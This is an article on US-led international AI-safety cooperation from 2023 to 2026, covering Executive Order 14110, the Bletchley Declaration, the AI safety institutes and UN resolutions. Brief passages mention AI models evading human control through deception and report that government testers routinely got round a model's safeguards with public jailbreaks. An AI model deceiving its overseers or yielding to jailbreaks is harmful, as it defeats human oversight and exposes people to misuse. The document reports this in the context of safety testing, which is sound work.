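# The Biden administration and international cooperation on AI safety, 2023 to 2025

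## The first week: an executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and a new institute

Between November 2023 and January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration joined or created several arrangements for governments to cooperate on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It endorsed a declaration at a summit in Britain, founded a national institute for testing AI models and linked it to foreign counterparts, proposed a resolution in the United Nations General Assembly, and signed a Council of Europe treaty. The main concern behind them was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023.

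Much of this cooperation began within four days. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies that the next president could revoke without Congress. On 1 and 2 November ministers and officials from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Vice President Kamala Harris, who had travelled to England for the summit, announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in a speech in London on 1 November.

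### What Biden told agencies to do abroad

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long. Most of those pages cover domestic matters, such as hiring, privacy and federal agencies' own use of AI. The instructions on international work, in Section 11, take up little more than one page.

Biden told the Secretary of State to lead work on "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and benefits. That meant persuading allies to back voluntary commitments like those US companies had already made, and developing common regulatory and accountability principles for foreign nations. Within 270 days, the Commerce Department had to plan a global effort on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security had to plan how to promote AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure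 abroad. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had a year to write a playbook on AI in developing countries and a global research agenda.

All of those dates fell within Biden's term. Commerce and Homeland Security each also had to report to the president 180 days after finishing their plans. If a department finished its plan on the deadline, 26 July 2024, its report would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office.

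In the order, Biden justified working with other governments by arguing that American leadership means building safeguards as well as technology, and promoting them "with the rest of the world". Harris gave a more practical reason in London. According to the White House transcript, she said that a model built in one country can affect billions of people elsewhere, so nations need "a common set of understandings". Shared principles would also spare governments and companies from conflicting national rules.

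Two aims of the plan were in some tension. A White House fact sheet on Harris's trip described rules made with allies and partners to reflect democratic values, an aim that suits a group of like-minded states. Biden's order also called for promoting safety principles among "our competitors", which requires including China. The British hosts ended up holding a meeting of each kind.

### The Bletchley Declaration

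On 1 November all the governments present, including China's, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems whose particular abilities could cause harm.

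The declaration's definition sets no threshold for size or computing power, and its use of "today" is ambiguous. The word could mean November 2023, in which case a great many later models meet the standard, or it could mean whenever the definition is applied, in which case the standard rises with the technology. Biden's order, signed two days before the declaration, identified models largely by how dangerous they are, while the declaration did so mostly by how capable they are. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception.

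The governments at Bletchley divided the risks into intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, where a system does not act as the people responsible for it intend. They expected both because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the power of frontier systems to amplify disinformation. They also acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which is strong language for a text that both the United States and China accepted.

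What they agreed to do about it was much weaker. Their agenda had two parts:

- to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, keeping it current as capabilities grow;
- to build "respective risk-based policies" in each country, including more transparency from developers, better evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and more expertise inside government.

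Under the Bletchley Declaration, each country kept the right to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, and the governments expressly accepted that their approaches might differ. They also endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but placed no enforceable duty on them. The declaration has no monitoring body or penalties. Its only dated commitment was to meet again in 2024, which the governments did in Seoul that May. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

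China and the United States therefore gave up little by agreeing to the declaration. It was valuable because both rival governments recognised loss of control and catastrophic misuse as problems. It also led to one lasting piece of work. The governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and the next day they backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

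### A smaller group and the companies

The second day's session on testing involved the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. Ten AI companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The chair's statement on that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), goes further on practical matters than the declaration. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. The tests would cover capabilities that threaten national security or public safety, or that could seriously harm society. Governments would share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so securely. They also planned to exchange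 staff and work towards common testing methods.

Even so, this was a statement of plans, and no one gained the power to stop a model's release. Governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and external evaluation would follow each country's own law. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the result more boldly, stating that participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. It also reported that the companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

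Several participants argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that governments treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves it safe, at least above certain levels of capability, or that governments begin testing models during training. Participants disagreed about openly released models, since openness might increase the danger but also helps outside researchers study safety. The chair left all these ideas for later summits.

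### Harris and the meaning of "safety"

The British government had focused the summit on frontier AI. In a speech at the US embassy the day before she joined it, Harris called AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons profound threats that "demand global action". She also described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images, and a father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition, and asked whether these harms were not existential for them. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to discrimination and disinformation.

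Delegates at Bletchley also held a range of views on which risks should come first, according to the UK government's account. Many wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks, and noted that governments could do both. There is a good case for Harris's choice. The harms she listed were already happening, and a public that sees officials ignore them has little reason to trust those officials about more speculative dangers.

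The argument for a narrower meaning of "safety" is mostly practical. It is easier for a small testing body to check whether a model helps someone build a pathogen than to check for every social harm, and rival governments are more likely to agree about pathogens than about what counts as disinformation. The wider meaning also tied "safety" to questions that divided Americans, which became a liability when the administration changed. The speech differed from the declaration only in emphasis, as the governments at Bletchley had also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the matters to address.

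### The mandate of the US AISI

The new institute's mandate reflected Harris's wide definition. The Commerce Department would house the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the White House fact sheet, the US AISI would write guidelines and build tools and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities. It would run evaluations itself, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It would also produce technical guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination".

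That guidance was for regulators to use. The institute itself could test models and advise on them, but it had no regulatory powers, so it could not license or ban them. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced in a press release that it would set up the institute on Biden's instructions. Because the administration founded the institute, rather than Congress, a later administration could remake it just as easily.

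The Commerce Department planned from the start for the American institute to coordinate with similar bodies in "ally and partner nations", beginning with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched at the summit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the delegates at Bletchley that she would commit the American institute to a formal partnership with the British one, Rappler reported.

### A memorandum with late deadlines

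Near the end of his term, on 24 October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. His 2023 order had required it, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Section 5 of the memorandum sets out a policy of advancing international agreements on AI and compares the task to the regimes that limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

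The main instruction was for the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, covering allies, competitors, the United Nations and the G7 group of large democracies. Biden wanted those norms to be as consistent as possible with Executive Order 14110 and with international texts the United States had supported, including the UN resolution of March 2024.

The department's 120-day deadline fell on 21 February 2025, after Biden left office on 20 January. The agencies' first progress reports were due after 270 days, on 21 July 2025, with further reports every year for at least five years. Biden therefore left nearly all of this long programme of diplomacy to a successor who did not share its aims.

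### The summits after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In another order that month, he told his advisers to review every policy and action that agencies had taken under the revoked order. The Bletchley Declaration contains no obligations that a government could cancel and no procedure for leaving, and the British government's page still lists the United States among the countries. The new administration showed its position through its actions at the next summits.

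At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

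Washington declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. CSIS described reported American objections to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. The best public guide to the reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, where he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, summarises his four priorities as keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making AI good for workers. He argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but that "it will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators", as quoted in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani,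 2025). Harris had counted disinformation among the dangers of AI, but Vance considered efforts to suppress it dangerous and attacked European rules that in his view push American companies into policing "so-called misinformation".

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution in favour of letting people innovate without first asking permission. Yet the refusal to sign the Paris declaration is weak evidence of how Washington would have treated another text like Bletchley's, because the Paris text had little to do with frontier risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also urged countries not to sign it, because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the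 summit a "missed opportunity". France had moved the agenda towards investment and adoption before Vance arrived, and the CSIS analysis found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents.

A year later, the United States did sign the Delhi Declaration, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. China signed too. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, and later counts were slightly higher. TIME reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser and the leader of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He offered other countries American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)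 lists new financing for buyers, a volunteer technical corps within the Peace Corps, and a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies, which would help reconcile the signature with the speech. That seems right but incomplete, because the Paris declaration was also non-binding, so the subject matter must have counted too. The Delhi text was mainly about spreading AI's economic benefits, which suits a government that wants to sell AI abroad. According to TIME, the companies' "frontier AI commitments" at the summit did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts at coordination, but Bengio presented a new edition of his scientific report in New Delhi. Switzerland has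 announced that it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, according to Brookings.

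## The US AI Safety Institute and the network of institutes

Governments agreed on principles at the summits, while the new AI safety institutes, starting with the American and British ones, did the technical work of testing models between summits. On 1 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between the US AISI and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI).

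According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, jointly test at least one publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. They would share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. Contracts mattered because companies controlled access to the models. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo said the partnership would speed up work "across the full spectrum of risks", echoing Harris's speech in London.

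In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the US AISI access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

### Two joint tests before release

That autumn, the two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before the model's release and published a summary about four weeks after release for Sonnet and two weeks after for o1.

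The institutes ran separate, complementary tests. They asked the models questions, set them tasks as agents (systems that use software tools over many steps) and had scientific experts probe their abilities. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and compared o1 with all four of these models. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

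| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

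In the machine-learning test, a score of 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved. The clearest new ability o1 showed was in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model had completed.

Comparing scores between the two reports is risky. The four models in the Sonnet report were also the four reference models in the o1 report, so the best score among them should have stayed about the same. But it rose from 47% to 58% on the British reasoning tasks and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning test. Either the institutes changed their methods or the scores vary considerably between runs. The institutes did adapt their agent designs for o1, because the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers.

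Only the American biology results are public, because the UK AISI chose not to publish its own. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes beat them when the US AISI gave it bioinformatics software. Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer harmful requests. The US AISI succeeded in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK AISI routinely got round the safeguards. The o1 report did not cover safeguards.

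The institutes called all these findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. But the tests gave the American government its own measurements of a company's model before the public could use it, which it had lacked at the time of the Bletchley summit. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health helped test o1, help that few outside evaluators could have arranged.

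### From Seoul to San Francisco

Raimondo wanted to extend this arrangement to more countries. On 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit began, she announced that the US AISI would help launch a global scientific network of safety institutes and convene the institutes near San Francisco later that year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* quotes her as wanting the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

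The same day, ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They were the same governments that had joined the session on testing at Bletchley. They shared an "ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps that it "may include", such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. The statement contains no deadlines, budget or decision-making procedure.

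When the Network met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not founding members. The US AISI became the first chair.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four priorities in their mission statement:

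- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing it;
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

The network's members qualified their plans under every heading with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent, reproducible and actionable, but put off deciding how to apply them.

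### The Network's first joint test

In October and November 2024, before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model together to see whether they would get the same results. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly, so they did not need a company's permission. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

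The teams used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the passage, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU measures performance in fourteen languages. The teams acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate strong models, but they wanted to compare methods, and familiar tests are suitable for that.

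On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US AISI measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK AISI 94.8%, and Singapore's institute 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

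The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, and this time the teams had created it deliberately by using different prompts. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

| Institute | Prompting | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
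| United Kingdom | basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

None of the three scores is a mistake. The American team spent more time getting the best performance out of the model, which makes sense for a tester who wants to know what a determined user could achieve. A simple prompt may be closer to ordinary use. But if two governments set the same danger threshold and tested in these two ways, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model crosses it.

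Only the US AISI ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had written its reasoning examples in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests, which is a practical reason to widen the membership.

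### The $11 million for synthetic content

The hosts also announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The main worries were fraud, impersonation and sexual imagery of children or of adults who had not consented. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the pledges:

| Source | Pledge |
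|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These add up to $11.27 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money. Including all four years of South Korea's pledge ($7.2 million) raises the total to about $16.7 million and makes South Korea the largest contributor.

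USAID also designated the American share for broader purposes than the headline suggests, namely capacity building, research and the use of safe AI in its partner countries, "including" research on synthetic content. The money was for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, during which the Trump administration dismantled USAID. It is unclear whether the agency had spent any of it by then.

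### Foreign influence and a narrow membership

On 21 November 2024, the day the San Francisco meeting ended, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the attorney general demanding information about foreign influence on American AI policy. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), which published the letter. His immediate target was a separate conference that the UK AISI was hosting in the city with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. Cruz argued that GovAI had lobbied in Washington and should have registered as a foreign agent.

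More broadly, Cruz complained that Biden was tying American policy to European rules, which would lead to censorship and put the country behind China. He pointed out that the administration had "no such explicit direction from Congress" for its work with Britain and the EU, and said it had not given Congress the memorandum with Britain. GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*).

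Cruz's point about Congress was well supported, but the rest of his case is weaker. He called the UK AISI a regulator, though it had no regulatory powers, and none of the Network's texts bound American companies. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft helped to fund, argues nearly the opposite. The EU was already writing rules for the largest models, almost all of them American, so the United States gained from direct contact with the officials responsible. On that view, the European rules would remain if the United States left the Network, but it would have less influence over them.

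Other critics thought the Network too narrow. China was not a member, and Kenya was the only African member. Raimondo called the partners "allies and like-minded partners" in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The Washington think tank New America argued in *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) that governments were treating AI as a winner-take-all arms race and that technical experts could not overcome this alone. It proposed wider dialogues, loosely modelled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear risks.

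CSIS accepted that developing countries might notice risks that the members had missed. But it worried that countries without technical staff would make cooperation more burdensome and agreement slower, so it suggested requiring new members to show some expertise. The case for leaving China out is stronger for detailed results on cyberattacks or pathogens, which are dangerous to share with a rival, than for advice on scoring a maths test. The Network's published work has mostly been of this less sensitive kind, so the members probably could have involved Chinese scientists in more of it at little risk.

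### Money and authority from Congress

The US AISI had a small budget for its task. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* criticized its budget of only $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, the smallest amount announced by any government in the paper's comparison. CSIS found that most institutes had budgets of around that size, though Britain's had about $65 million a year. For 2025, Biden asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the institute and related work on AI standards.

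Congress never authorised the US AISI in law. Two bills in 2024 would have done so (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee approved one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, by voice vote, MeriTalk reported, but the legislative database AGORA lists it as defunct (*Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024).

House members argued about funding. Representative Frank Lucas defended funding in line with the existing budget and did not want to "hand over a blank check", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Large AI companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged Congress in October to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Congress passed some AI provisions in the annual defence bill that December, but Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) describes them as instructions to defence agencies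 about adopting the technology.

Republicans later took up the idea. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the institute's successor in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until members had a better idea of the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House and the Senate still had to pass the bill. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, the same as for 2024.

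### New names and a British coordinator

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to develop security guidelines for AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

The Network also dropped "safety" from its name. At a December 2025 meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten founding members remained, including the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American aim in the Network is to promote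 practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Raimondo had spoken in fairly similar terms of like-minded partners.

In February 2026 the members published the points they agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and check transcripts for errors. They should also state how uncertain their results are and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

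The Network completed its first full guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the user. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects, including model settings, scoring rules, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and debugging. Differences in these areas had caused the American, British and Singaporean scores to diverge in 2024. The guidance is voluntary and technical, and progress was slow, but it addresses a problem the Network had found through its own work.

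### The dispute over British access

Cooperation on the companies' newest models was more fragile. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in early September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute. Later that month the press learned that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers.

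The White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It also wanted the American review to come first "because they're American companies", as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Politico, reported that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited British access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The White House's request may not explain the first refusal, unless it had made the request privately some weeks earlier.

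There is a reasonable security argument for the request, since each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from. But in 2024 the two institutes had tested models during the same period before release. Requiring one to finish first leaves the other less time to test, and the developer less chance to act on the second institute's findings.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, so American companies could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and their government, because the 2024 agreements gave it no right to see a model.

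### CAISSI and the White House

By October 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

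In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The head of NIST was filling in as the centre's director, because the administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was still $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's.

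CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. CAISSI still has a role in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release, but outsiders cannot check its work as they could check the reports on Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

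## The UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. The Biden administration went to the Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, to find principles that every country could accept. By comparison, only 28 countries took part in the Bletchley summit, and the Network that followed it had ten founding members.

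### From draft to adoption

The United States circulated its draft of the resolution on 13 December 2023, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, called the aim of winning over all 193 members "crazily ambitious". She argued that the main producers of AI systems had a special obligation to lead on the subject.

American diplomats chose the Assembly over the smaller Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. Critics had complained that earlier AI agreements left developing countries out. An administration official told Roll Call (2024) that the resolution built on the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

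After circulating a draft, the United States held more than 40 hours of meetings at which other delegations proposed changes. US officials told The National (2024) that they had considered thousands of suggested edits and heard from more than 120 countries. They admitted to "lots of heated conversations", and one official said the United States had accepted most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested. According to most reports, the talks lasted about three months, which fits the 14 weeks between the first draft and adoption. In a White House statement, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said "nearly four months", perhaps counting earlier informal talks.

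Developing countries wanted the text to recognise that AI threatens jobs and that people need electricity and broadband before they can benefit from it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The final version encourages research on AI's effects on labour markets and support for workers harmed by them. It refers more vaguely to "digital infrastructure connectivity" and does not mention electricity.

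At least one American proposal became weaker. Under the December draft, governments would have supported "human decision-making alternatives" for people harmed by an AI system. The final text lists these alternatives as one option among several, to be used "where appropriate and relevant".

The United States submitted the text on 11 March with 54 co-sponsors. On 21 March, according to the official record (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, 2024), a UN official read out the names of the countries that had since joined them, including China. The Assembly's president then asked whether members wished to adopt the text, and it passed without a vote because nobody requested one.

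Thomas-Greenfield said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". That was an exaggeration, because adoption without a vote shows only that no one blocked the text. Russia, Cuba and Mexico did not co-sponsor it. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position minutes after the adoption, but the Assembly's president refused because the meeting had moved on to another item. She insisted that she had asked in time.

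The meeting record also confirms that the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March. The draft is dated 11 March, the day it was submitted.

News reports differ slightly on the number of co-sponsors. Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution*, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) counted 123 besides the United States, while the South China Morning Post counted 122, including China. The UN's list supports the lower figure, since it contains 123 countries, including the United States, once repeated names are removed.

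### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) has thirteen operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done. The first four are mainly about development. Governments resolved to close the "digital divides" between and within countries, and to use AI to speed up progress on the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which include ending hunger and providing clean energy.

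The resolution called for help for developing countries with skills, funding, computing resources and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". US ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States understood those words to mean on "a voluntary basis". Under that reading, American companies would not have to hand over their technology.

In the fifth paragraph, the Assembly reaffirmed that people have the same human rights online as offline, including at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning. It called on all states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights.

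This is the strongest demand in the resolution, but the Assembly did not name any forbidden uses or say who decides which risks are undue. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, bans specific practices such as social scoring, where authorities rate people by their behaviour.

The sixth paragraph lists 17 kinds of measure that governments should encourage at home. They include:

- testing systems for risks before release;
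- ways for users and outsiders to report faults and misuse;
- watermarks or labels on AI-generated content;
- protection of personal data and copyright;
- work against bias, and training data in more languages.

Governments "encouraged" each other to take these steps "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so a state that takes none of the steps breaks no rule. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal analysis, notes that the resolution does not start work on a treaty or propose an international body to govern AI. The Assembly provided no new money and did not ask governments to report on what they had done.

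The resolution's preamble limits the text to AI systems "in the non-military domain", without defining that domain's boundaries. The Biden administration dealt with military uses separately, through a non-binding political declaration that 54 countries had backed by October 2024.

### A different idea of safety

The Assembly described safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and privacy, and oriented towards sustainable development. It did not single out frontier AI or mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, which had worried the governments at Bletchley. It came closest to those concerns when it warned that improper or malicious uses of AI could increase accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

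Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI posed "existential" challenges, but her examples were deepfakes in elections, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs. Harris had used the word in the same broad way in London. The emphasis suited this audience, because most UN members had no frontier AI company and many were more worried about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it.

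The definition is of little use for judging a frontier model, however. On a strict reading, "explainable" would exclude every large language model of 2024, since nobody could fully explain how these models produced their answers. The definition also does not directly address whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The resolution's support for testing before release was more relevant to the US AISI's work.

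### China's resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second AI resolution, proposed by China, without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about helping developing countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use AI. Its more than 140 sponsors included the United States, as well as Russia, which had not sponsored the American text.

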